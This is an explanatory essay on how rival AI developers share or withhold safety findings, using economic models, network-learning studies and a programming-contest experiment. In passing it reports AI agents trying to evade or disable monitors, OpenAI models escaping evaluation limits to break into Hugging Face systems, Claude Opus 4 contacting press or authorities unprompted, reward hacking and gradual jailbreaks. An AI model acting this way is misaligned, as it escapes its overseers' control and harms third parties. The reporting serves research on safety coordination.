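# Secrecy and sharing of safety findings among rival AI developers

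## What a safety finding is and how it can pass between rival developers

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train the most capable AI models. Each also studies how its own models can go wrong and makes research bets, committing people and computing power to one approach to safety without knowing whether it will work. A safety finding is a result about how an AI system can fail, or about how people can detect or prevent the failure. Whether the world gains from five labs trying five approaches depends largely on diffusion, the passage of a finding from the lab that made it to another lab that can still act on it.

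In late 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists all five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, as signatories of a White House accord on AI safety. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, also counts Microsoft among the top labs. Chinese companies compete with them largely through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The labs compete because being first can bring rewards such as a larger market share, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The American leaders also have huge investments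 to defend against cheaper open-weight models, which trailed theirs by just over four months, according to a Mozilla estimate in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

### Five kinds of finding

The most familiar kind of safety finding is a test result on a particular model. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of misaligned outcomes, in which the model does something its developer did not want, fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra in one of its internal computer-use tests.

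Methods for training or monitoring are another kind of safety finding. In October 2026 OpenAI described testing monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which AI agents tried to evade the monitors or switch them off. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports this example and also gives a good example of a negative result, meaning evidence that a method does not work. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that single-prompt tests, and counts of how often a model refuses harmful requests, may not reveal how the model behaves in real use.

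Another kind of finding is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A common one is the jailbreak, in which a user gets past a model's safeguards by gradually shifting the context of a conversation until the model gives information that it would have refused at the start. The last kind is a report of an incident, such as the news that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the limits of an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

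One piece of work can yield more than one kind of safety finding. For example, a study might produce the negative result that single-prompt tests miss problems, along with a transcript that exposes a weakness by showing how persistent prompting overcame a model's safeguards. A lab may well want to publish the lesson about testing without the transcript.

A finding's value to a rival depends first on how well it carries over to a different model. Test figures carry over poorly, so Anthropic learns almost nothing from Astra's 3.4% about how often its own Claude models stray. Such figures are more useful as warnings. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes how a developer might revise its own safety levels or preparedness framework, the rules that tie dangers to precautions, after hearing of a new capability or risk elsewhere. Methods carry over better, and Felstead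 (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects sharing them to spread techniques that work and keep labs from duplicating work.

Negative results also save a rival effort, if they arrive before it has spent the money. They can also correct false confidence. For example, a developer that clears its models for release based on refusal rates has reason to recheck them if a negative result casts doubt on that measure. News of a weakness is useful to a rival whose model shares it, especially before attackers find it, so sharing it quickly matters more than it does for a training method. Incident reports are particularly valuable because a lab cannot easily learn the same things by experiment without risking the accident itself. Felstead proposes that labs also share near misses, so that one does not repeat another's mistake.

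Some safety findings are more dangerous to publish than others, and weaknesses are the most dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in its *Progress Update* that it wants to share some material privately because of its "information hazards", the harm that can follow simply from the wrong people knowing something. The risk of publishing methods varies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) consider it relatively unproblematic to publish work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal numbers. They think some research on resisting attacks is safer unpublished, since attackers would learn what they had to defeat. Test results are mostly harmless to publish, with a large exception for tests of whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or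 nuclear weapons. Negative results are usually safe too, but proof that a safeguard now in use does not work could help anyone trying to get past it.

Incident reports are probably the safety findings that do the most harm to the developer that discloses them. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* he cites the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that show a "loss of control". Whatever the court decides, developers can see that an incident may be used against them once outsiders know of it. Test results can help or hurt a developer's reputation. OpenAI published both kinds for Astra, including the finding that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A developer loses an advantage when it shares a method that improves its product. It loses little by disclosing a negative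 result, apart from the time spent writing it up.

Askell and colleagues list low exposure among the conditions that help rivals cooperate, meaning that a company should not lose much if it cooperates and the others do not. They were writing about investment in safety generally, but the condition also fits the exchange of findings. By that measure, negative results look like the best of the five to share, because they are useful and mostly safe, and a lab loses little by giving them away. But nobody outside the lab notices when a negative result is not shared.

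### Six routes

A finding can leave the lab that made it in several ways:

- Publication, in a paper, a blog post or the documentation that accompanies a model, puts the finding before every rival at once, and before every attacker.
- Private exchange keeps it among named organisations under an agreement, such as the one on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities that Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates to March 2025.
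- In a cross-lab evaluation one developer runs safety tests on another's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot.
- Third-party evaluators, organisations that test or review models they did not build, see inside a lab and may publish what they learn there.
- Staff who change employer take what they remember with them, and companies bid hard for such people: Felstead points to the package of more than $200 million with which Meta lured Ruoming Pang from Apple.
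- A legal duty can force disclosure, as the EU's AI Act does when it requires the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report.

Not all of these routes lead to rivals. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, defines information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for collective learning. Incident reporting, by contrast, is a formal notice to a designated public authority. A lab could meet a reporting duty in full, and its competitors would learn nothing unless the authority passed the information on.

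Much the same is true of outside evaluators. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promises them deep access to its internal models and systems. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish what it discovers. Other labs get only what Goodfire publishes. The signatories of the White House accord have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. This will put more outsiders inside more labs, but it won't by itself pass any findings from one lab to another.

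Rival developers can exchange findings privately without a standing body. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). It is hard to tell which safety findings, if any, researchers take with them when they change employers, since their pay packages show only what an employer thinks they are worth.

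### Conclusion, evidence and tools

A developer that shares a safety finding must decide how much to share. It can share only the conclusion, add the evidence so that others can check it, or provide the tools (the code, prompts, data or models) that others would need to reproduce the result.

In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They published the conclusion and some of its limits: the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery from the public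 statement.

An organisation that runs encrypted systems needs only the conclusion to act. It can move to the new standards, as both companies say they are doing in the first half of 2027 rather than over several years as planned. A cryptographer who doubts the claim has nothing to check. A third lab that wonders whether its own unreleased model could find the same weaknesses is even worse off, because it would need the methods, which are exactly what an attacker would want.

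Even the conclusion alone reveals that a search of this sort can succeed, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to begin one. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two labs made this discovery separately, which lends her view some support.

OpenAI's figures for Astra raise the same problem in a milder form. The test is internal, so although Google can read that the rate fell to 3.4%, it cannot tell whether OpenAI scored the answers leniently or how its own Gemini models would score. Transcripts and scoring rules would settle the doubt about leniency, but Google would need the test itself to compare its models.

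*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions two shared testing tools, Inspect, from the British government's AI safety institute, and Moonshot, from a foundation in Singapore. An international network of AI safety institutes used both in a pilot testing exercise. Bucknall and colleagues judge that general frameworks like these are unlikely to expose sensitive details. The questions used to test a model for weapons knowledge, and the model's answers, are more likely to expose them, and Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as a harder area for cooperation between rivals.

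A developer may be able to make a conclusion credible without releasing the evidence. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish finding out what data a model was trained on, which could reveal a great deal, from the narrower task of confirming a developer's claim that it used a given dataset. They also describe verifiable audits, whose reported results outsiders could check for accuracy. Much of this was immature in 2025. They called methods for verifying the use of computing hardware nascent and found formal proofs about the behaviour of language models inadequate. A cruder substitute is to have an evaluator see the evidence and publish a judgement. The rival must then trust the evaluator, which may be easier than trusting the developer.

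### Safety findings and capability findings

A capability finding is a result about what a system can do or how to make it do more. Many results are both safety findings and capability findings, so it isn't enough to say that labs should share the first kind and may keep the second.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Human raters judge a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. Bucknall and colleagues call performance gains that accompany safety gains "capability externalities". Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with improving human feedback. None of the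 80 dealt with controlling a model that might be working against its developer. A good part of what these companies published as safety research was therefore closely related to their products, though Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that unpublished work may look different.

Tests for dangerous abilities also blur the distinction between safety and capability research. A lab tests whether its model can break encryption for safety reasons, to learn what the model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time. But if the model succeeds, the lab has found a capability, and the method behind it is an attack. A safety finding that would also help someone build a stronger system, or misuse an existing one, is a dual-use finding.

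Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of joint safety work between rival states. It could advance the capabilities of everyone's systems, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They find these risks lower for verification methods and written protocols than for shared infrastructure and evaluations. Some of the national-security concerns don't apply between two companies in the same country, but the concern about helping a competitor catch up still does.

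*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), whose more than 100 contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. It says developers can often share much of what they learn about safety at "little to no competitive cost". That seems right for incident lessons stripped of detail, or for a warning that a common test is misleading. But it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and the exception is broad, because a company would use it to cover a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful. The company also decides how to classify its own findings, and if it calls a method a capability finding and keeps it secret, outsiders who have never seen the method can't challenge that decision.

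## How much several labs' separate research is worth when results stay private

Economists studied the value of competing research efforts long before AI companies existed, and much of that work concerned weapons. In a 1961 article, Richard Nelson, who had worked at the RAND Corporation, asked how many prototypes of a new fighter the US Air Force should pay for when it wants only one design. He concluded that it should often pay for more than one, and his reasoning also makes a case for several labs trying different approaches to AI safety. But the Air Force in his example sees every test result, while rival labs don't see each other's.

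### Parallel research with one buyer

Scherer (2011) works through Nelson's numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A buyer that builds one prototype can expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. Building two raises the chance of at least one good design to 64%, which lowers the expected total cost to $88 million and the expected wait to 50.8 months. A third prototype saves about four more months for about $3 million, which is worth it if a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million.

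Suppose two companies each build a prototype, keep the test results to themselves and finish whatever design they have. The first aircraft still arrives after 50.8 months on average. But the two companies together spend $180 million instead of $88 million, and each can expect to wait 58 months for its own aircraft, the same as if it were working alone. Nelson warned against "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts", and his example supports competition between designs, but it gives much weaker support to competition between companies that hide their tests.

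*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an earlier version written for RAND, gives the clearest account of the conditions that favour parallel work: the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system. AI safety research plausibly meets the first two. Whether it meets the third depends on the approach. A lab can try a new monitoring method on a model it already has, but testing a new way of training frontier models may require a training run almost as expensive as the product.

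Scherer objects that Nelson considered only prototypes built at the same time. A patient buyer could build one, test it, and start another only if the first turned out poor. Up to three attempts in succession would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but would take 65.7 months. Scherer also found that working in sequence becomes more attractive when one project's results improve the odds of the next, and that working in parallel becomes more attractive when simultaneous projects learn from each other. Both kinds of learning require results to pass between projects, so labs that keep everything private pay for parallel research without getting either.

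The best-known case of parallel research had a single sponsor. American defence authorities at first backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods by their perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant eleven months later. Anyone who had chosen only one method in 1941 could easily have chosen wrongly. Because one sponsor funded all five, it could compare them and stop funding any that wasn't working.

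### Four labs with one bet each

The value of several labs' separate research depends heavily on whether results spread between them. In a simple model, four labs each try one approach, and each approach has an independent 0.3 probability of success. All four fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.24, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.76. If results don't spread, though, any given lab has a working method with probability only 0.30, and the chance that all four have one is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008.

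The relevant number depends on how harm comes about. If one safe lab could protect everybody, perhaps because its systems could contain the failures of the others, the relevant number is 0.76. If the danger lies with whichever lab first reaches some capability, and nobody can tell in advance which lab that will be, it is 0.30. If a single unsafe developer is enough to cause serious harm, every lab needs a working method, and the chance of that is less than one in a hundred. The break-in of July 2026 was a small-scale harm of this last kind, since any better safeguards OpenAI's rivals may have had did not protect Hugging Face.

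Let d be the chance that another lab's success, if it has one, reaches a given lab in time for use. The given lab ends up without a method only if its own bet fails and no other lab supplies one. Its own bet fails with probability 1 − p. Any one of the others supplies a method if it succeeds and the finding arrives, which has probability dp, and so fails to supply one with probability 1 − dp. With n labs there are n − 1 others, and the chance that the given lab has a working method is

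P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − dp)^(n−1).

For four labs, with p = 0.3 and d = 0.5, each lab's chance of finding the result or hearing about it from another lab is 1 − 0.7 × 0.85³, or 0.57. That chance is 0.30 when d = 0 and 0.76 when d = 1, so a 50% chance of hearing about each success closes more than half the gap between complete secrecy and full sharing.

The chance that all four labs have a method also depends on how they share findings. A lab might share each finding with rivals separately, perhaps through private agreements, so that one rival may hear of it and another may not. Or it might either publish to everyone or tell no one. A given lab is equally likely to have the method in both cases, but the chance that all four have it is quite different.

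| Chance that a success reaches another lab (d) | A given lab has a method | All four have one, if findings pass lab by lab | All four have one, if labs tell everyone or no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Someone who worries about the least safe developer should prefer publication to a patchwork of bilateral deals, even if the average lab hears as much either way, because the lab that the deals leave out is the one that causes the trouble.

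A d as low as 0.5 is plausible because several things have to go right. The lab with the finding must decide to disclose it, the other lab must notice and believe it, the method must work on a different model, and there must be time left to use it. If each had an independent 80% chance, d would be only 0.41.

### Comparison with one joint project

Some people would replace the competing frontier developers with a single joint project. If it ran several independent teams that shared everything, each with the same 0.3 chance of finding a working method, the project's chance of having one would be 0.51 with two teams, 0.66 with three and 0.76 with four. With only one team it would be 0.30, the same as for a lab on its own.

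By the formula, a rival lab does as well as the two-team project when d is about 0.37, and as well as the three-team project when d is about 0.71. The rivals would have to share everything to match four teams. So competitors whose results leak fairly often can equal a joint project that has cut its research to two lines of work. The formula assumes that the project's teams share everything with each other, but a real project might withhold results from its own staff.

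The rivals look worse if one unsafe developer is enough to cause harm, because every developer then needs a method. The joint project is the only developer in its world, so the chance that every developer has a method is just its own chance of having one. Four rivals whose findings pass lab by lab need a d of about 0.77, rather than 0.37, to match a joint project with two teams on this measure. At d = 0.5, their chance is 0.27, slightly below that of a joint project with a single team.

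These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows p or d for real safety research and success is rarely all or nothing. Some of the pattern holds for other values, however. If p = 0.05, full sharing raises a given lab's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.19, nearly four times as much. If p = 0.8, it raises that chance from 0.8 to almost 1, only a quarter more. Secrecy therefore reduces a lab's chance of success by a larger proportion when the problems are harder.

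The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Labs read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and train broadly similar models, so an approach that fails for one may well fail for all. If the four bets succeed or fail together half the time and are independent the other half, the chance that some lab succeeds drops from 0.76 to 0.53, and a given lab's chance at d = 0.5 drops from 0.57 to 0.44. With perfect correlation both are 0.30, however much the labs share, because no lab has a result the others lack.

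Correlation makes it more likely that all four labs succeed or all four fail. It is hard to say how correlated the real bets are. Human feedback was prominent in Delaney and colleagues' count, which suggests that the three companies they studied favoured at least some of the same approaches. A joint project's bets would also be correlated if its teams took their assumptions from the same director.

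### Failures that nobody hears about

The formula counts only successes, but most research bets fail, and hidden failures have a cost too.

Suppose there are ten plausible approaches to some safety problem and each of four labs can test three. If each lab chooses at random, without knowing what the others have chosen, there is a 0.7 chance that a given lab skips any one approach and a 0.24 chance that all four skip it. On average, the labs' twelve tests cover 7.6 approaches, and more than four of the tests repeat another lab's work. Coordinated labs would cover all ten and have two tests left over to check doubtful results.

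The labs could get much of this benefit without a common plan. If each of the four labs tests one approach per round, publishes its failures, and then picks at random from the approaches nobody has tried, together they cover about 9.1 approaches on average. Labs can still test the same approach in the same round, since they don't announce their choices beforehand, but they never repeat one from an earlier round.

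Assuming that labs choose at random probably overstates how many approaches secretive labs cover between them. If all four find the same three approaches attractive, they cover only three of the ten, and each concludes that it has made a reasonable search without knowing that nobody has tried the other seven.

Still, repeating a test can be useful. The first lab may have made a mistake or had bad luck, and a lab that tries again without knowing about the failure may find that the approach works. This is the starting point for a serious argument against early sharing, because a lab that knew about the failure might not try the approach at all.

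### How early sharing can narrow the search

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each tests the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. Those two each get a mildly discouraging result, one that occurs 40% of the time if the new treatment is better and 60% if it is worse.

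When all four researchers hear both results, even the most optimistic one's estimate for the new treatment falls to 0.46, so they all work on the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one from that work and never get the evidence that would correct their mistake. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If the optimist had known only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 0.56, and she would have run another trial of the new treatment.

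Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He compared a circle, in which each researcher hears only from two neighbours, with a group in which everybody hears from everybody. The circle reached the truth more often but more slowly. He found the same trade-off across all possible networks of three to six people, where those with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable. After a disappointing round, four times as many people changed course in the fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group of six. In a network with few links, unlucky results spread slowly enough for somebody else to get a better result.

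The history of stomach ulcers suggests that such mistakes happen. Some doctors in the first half of the twentieth century thought bacteria caused ulcers. Researchers gave up the idea after a large study in the 1950s found no bacteria in the human stomach, and took it up again only after Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered *Helicobacter pylori* about thirty years later.

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, finds that extreme initial beliefs, like limited information, can keep several approaches alive, because researchers who hold them aren't discouraged by a few bad results. But if researchers are both stubborn and poorly informed, the diversity lasts indefinitely and the group fails to agree on the truth. A group needs disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. On Zollman's account, labs whose leaders are already strongly attached to their own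 approach therefore have little to gain from secrecy and a good deal to lose.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in 2007 using a different kind of model. The agents in their simulation search among many possible solutions to a complicated problem and copy a neighbour who is doing better. Well-connected groups improve quickly at first, but too many of their members end up refining the same decent solution. Poorly connected groups take longer but eventually find better ones. Copying alone causes the well-connected groups' worse results, since no agent in this model is misled by bad evidence.

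Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the kind of model that Zollman used and found that the benefit of fewer connections did not hold across different parameter values. The benefit appears mainly when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the options. Otherwise, more connected groups are about as reliable and learn faster. These results conflict with Zollman's report that the ordering of his three main networks survived changes in the payoffs and the number of options. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting connections is poor advice for real communities.

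That seems the better general lesson, but the exception may apply to frontier labs. There are only a handful of them, a test of a safety method may involve one or two models, and a real improvement may be too small to distinguish from noise. These are roughly the conditions in which Zollman's effect persists. Labs could also address the problem by running larger tests instead of keeping results secret. If each of Zollman's two researchers had got a misleading result only 20% of the time, the chance of both being misled would have been 4% rather than 16%.

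His simulations don't support complete secrecy either. Every member of his sparse networks can hear from at least one other, and a good result eventually reaches everyone. If a lab that hears from nobody abandons a good approach after a run of bad luck, no other lab's results can prompt it to try again.

Even when labs keep their evidence private, they can see which products a rival launches, whom it hires and which research teams it closes. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of the field, shows what can go wrong when people see only each other's choices. Suppose a bag holds red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three, then says aloud which colour seems more common. You are fourth and have drawn two blue and one red, but all three people before you said red. The first must have seen at least two reds, which cancels out your own draw, and the other two answers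 add a little more weight. So you say red, as does everyone after you, and nobody learns that you drew mostly blue. The group can settle on the wrong colour even though its combined draws pointed to the right one. Groups in laboratory experiments have largely behaved this way, though some people trust their own draw, which helps those who come after them.

The players would stop herding if they showed each other their marbles instead of only announcing their guesses. Similarly, when a lab closes a team working on some method without explaining why, its rivals see the decision but not what the team found. They may take the closure for a negative result when the team actually ran out of money or lost its leader. Keeping evidence secret can therefore cause the herding that people hope secrecy will prevent.

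### A contest with and without disclosure

Simulated researchers follow whatever rules their designer gives them. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested disclosure on real people. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, an online platform for programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write an algorithm for comparing and labelling genetic sequences, a problem from Harvard Medical School. An automated test scored each submission for accuracy and speed.

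The researchers divided the participants at random, while balancing for skill, into three groups of nearly equal size. In the final-disclosure group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the intermediate-disclosure group, everyone could see each submission immediately. A mixed group worked privately for the first week and openly for the second. In the intermediate-disclosure group, the people who wrote the best solutions split the prize money with those whose earlier code they said they had used. All participants could see the scores and rankings of others in their group.

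| | Private until the end | Private, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness reduced effort. Fewer people took part in the open group, and those who did reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the private group. Openness also narrowed the search, as Lazer and Friedman's model would predict. The open group's submissions were more concentrated on a few approaches, all from the better half of those tried in the whole experiment. Nearly every active participant read other people's code, about 34 submissions each.

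Yet the open group produced the best algorithm by a wide margin. It converged on a good approach and kept improving it, while the private group put in more effort but spent much of it on approaches that failed. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from this, because each regime had only one trial and the early favourite might have been a dead end on another problem. They expect openness to do best where people already know roughly what kind of solution works, and final disclosure where trying many approaches is more valuable.

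Much of AI safety looks like the second case. Nobody has a method that reliably keeps a highly capable model within its instructions, so labs have no proven approach to refine. But parts of the field are more mature. If several labs already use monitors that watch an agent's actions and want those monitors to miss less, their problem is closer to the contest problem, because they have a known approach and a score to improve.

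Sharing can leave each lab better off even if it reduces effort. Suppose labs expected free results from their rivals and invested less, so that each bet's chance of success fell from 0.3 to 0.2. The chance that at least one lab succeeds would fall from 0.76 to 0.59. But with full diffusion, every lab would have a 0.59 chance of getting the result, almost twice the 0.30 it has under secrecy. A given lab would do better under secrecy only if free-riding pushed each bet's chance below about 0.09.

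The contest also differs from commercial secrecy in that even the private group's work became available at the end. Boudreau and Lakhani compared immediate disclosure with disclosure two weeks later, whereas a company may keep a result private for years or forever. If a company never releases a finding, its rivals may keep some independence in their research, but they never get to use the finding.

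### When to share and what to share

After a week of private work, the mixed group had 25 approaches, almost as many as the private group's 27. A week of openness then raised the best score from 71 to 83, and the mixed group's median was the highest of the three groups. This is only one trial, but it fits the idea of transient diversity, which holds that people should first commit to different approaches and then pool what they have learned.

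Labs would therefore delay sharing half-finished methods only briefly, until a date fixed in advance. The delay has to be short because a finding helps a rival only if it arrives before the rival has trained or released its next model. Once a lab has a method that works, the case for waiting is weak, since every month of delay lowers d and the search that independence was protecting has already succeeded. Other labs can keep working on alternatives, and some should, in case the method fails on their models.

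The argument for delay doesn't apply to weaknesses and incidents, because a report that a safeguard has failed isn't a proposed solution that every lab might copy.

Deciding whether to publish early is harder with negative results. Early publication saves duplicated work, but in Zollman's example two unlucky failures were enough to make researchers abandon the better treatment. The danger is greatest when a lab announces only that an approach doesn't work. It should also say which model it used, how many tests it ran, how large an effect it could have detected and what it didn't try. A rival can then tell a broad failure from a small test that happened to go badly, and decide whether a second attempt is worth the money.

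Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, give some support for separating evidence from conclusions. They gave people in 16-person networks a complex problem to solve and varied who was connected to whom. In densely clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also in contact with each other, people gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. To get more diverse information without narrowing their theories, labs could share test data, failed experiments and incident records early and freely, but wait a little longer to share opinions about which approach is most promising. Companies tend to do the reverse, since publishing a confident blog post about an approach has fewer downsides for them than publishing a list of failures.

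## Why developers publish some safety findings and withhold others

A safety team can publish its finished research, delay it, show it to a few rivals in confidence or keep it inside the company. The researchers rarely make that choice alone. They decide whether to write the work up, and then managers, lawyers and press officers can object. Every extra reviewer makes publication less likely. If four people must approve a paper and each independently says yes nine times in ten, about two papers in three are approved.

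*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, uses the term "safety hoarding" for cases in which a lab withholds important safety research for commercial reasons, including publicity and regulation. The post expresses confidence that labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less confidence about why, and suggests that ordinary explanations such as lack of time probably account for most of it. The term excludes jailbreaks and other findings that could clearly be used to do harm. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a lab is hoarding a finding or has left it unpublished for another reason.

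### Reasons to withhold

Writing a good paper takes weeks of checking and redrafting after the researchers have learned what they needed to know, and their employer usually wants them to spend that time improving the next model. Much safety engineering also consists of small improvements to published methods, and researchers may not think any one of them is worth a paper, even if together they matter a good deal. Lack of time is less of an obstacle to informal sharing. An engineer could explain a failed experiment to her counterpart at another lab in an hour if her company allowed it, and a lab can put rough notes on a blog.

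Commercial advantage is harder to overcome. Business customers want models that do what they ask, so a lab can improve its product by learning how to stop reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a scoring rule without doing the job. The lab may also want to keep a method secret until regulation tightens, when it could comply faster than its competitors. These motives discourage private sharing at least as much as publication, because the lab would be helping a competitor without getting public credit.

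A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* doubted that this motive extends to research on catastrophic risks. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but they have little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of global catastrophe, since they face that risk whichever company they buy from. The author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and may also be a warning of something much worse. The commenter accepted this, and the overlap has probably grown as companies have given AI agents more access to their systems. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to keep some research on loss of control private, but a weaker reason to withhold research on dangers that customers never notice.

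Bad press in particular discourages publication. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the press or the authorities on its own initiative in tests that gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing. One commenter thought the company had received bad press because of its openness. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran similar tests on OpenAI's models, every model from both companies occasionally did the same thing, with Claude Opus 4 doing it only modestly more often than the others.

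A lab may also avoid publishing a problem it can't solve, or a remedy it considers too expensive to use, because either invites awkward questions. Sharing these findings confidentially with other labs avoids most of this embarrassment if nobody leaks them.

Legal risk affects both publishing a finding and sharing it privately with rivals. General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, but took about ten years to recall the cars, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*. It paid $625 million in compensation for 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government. A lawyer could conclude that companies should disclose problems early, because doing so would have cost General Motors less, or that they should write less down, because the company's own records helped to show what it knew. Sending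 a finding privately to a rival creates another record that a court might demand, and competition law gives lawyers a further reason to discourage it.

Some dual-use findings would help attackers. The standard way to handle these in computer security is what *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) calls coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Hall, Mundahl and Park point out that the flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes the attack, and that publication teaches other designers what to avoid. The method suits jailbreaks less well, because a jailbreak may work on several companies' models and have no complete fix, but that is a reason to tell more developers privately and wait longer before telling the public.

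Other dual-use findings would help developers build stronger models. Sharing these privately does little to reduce the risk, because rival frontier labs are the organisations best able to use the findings for that purpose.

Finally, publishing a test can ruin it, because developers train models on text from the web and a model may have seen the questions before anyone tests it. The researcher Alex Turner has also suggested that training a model on descriptions of misbehaving AI systems might make it more likely to misbehave, which he calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". But he doubts that self-censorship by researchers would make a difference among the trillions of other words in the training data. Developers can also filter that data, and they can publish how a test works and what it found while keeping the questions private.

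| Reason to withhold | Effect on publication | Effect on private exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Often prevents it | Small, since a rough account will do |
| Commercial advantage | Often prevents it | At least as strong, since the recipient competes |
| Bad press | Often prevents it | Small unless someone leaks |
| Legal exposure | Discourages it | Discourages it too |
| Content that helps attackers | Delays or prevents it | Small if the recipient has good security |
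| Content that helps build stronger models | Discourages it | At least as strong among frontier labs |
| Tests that lose value | Prevents release of the questions | Small if the recipient keeps them out of training |

### Human feedback as a test case

Deciding whether to share a dual-use method can be hard, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version together. They wanted a way to get AI systems to do what people want when nobody can write down exactly what that is. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A model learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained to earn a high predicted score. They used this method to teach the robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

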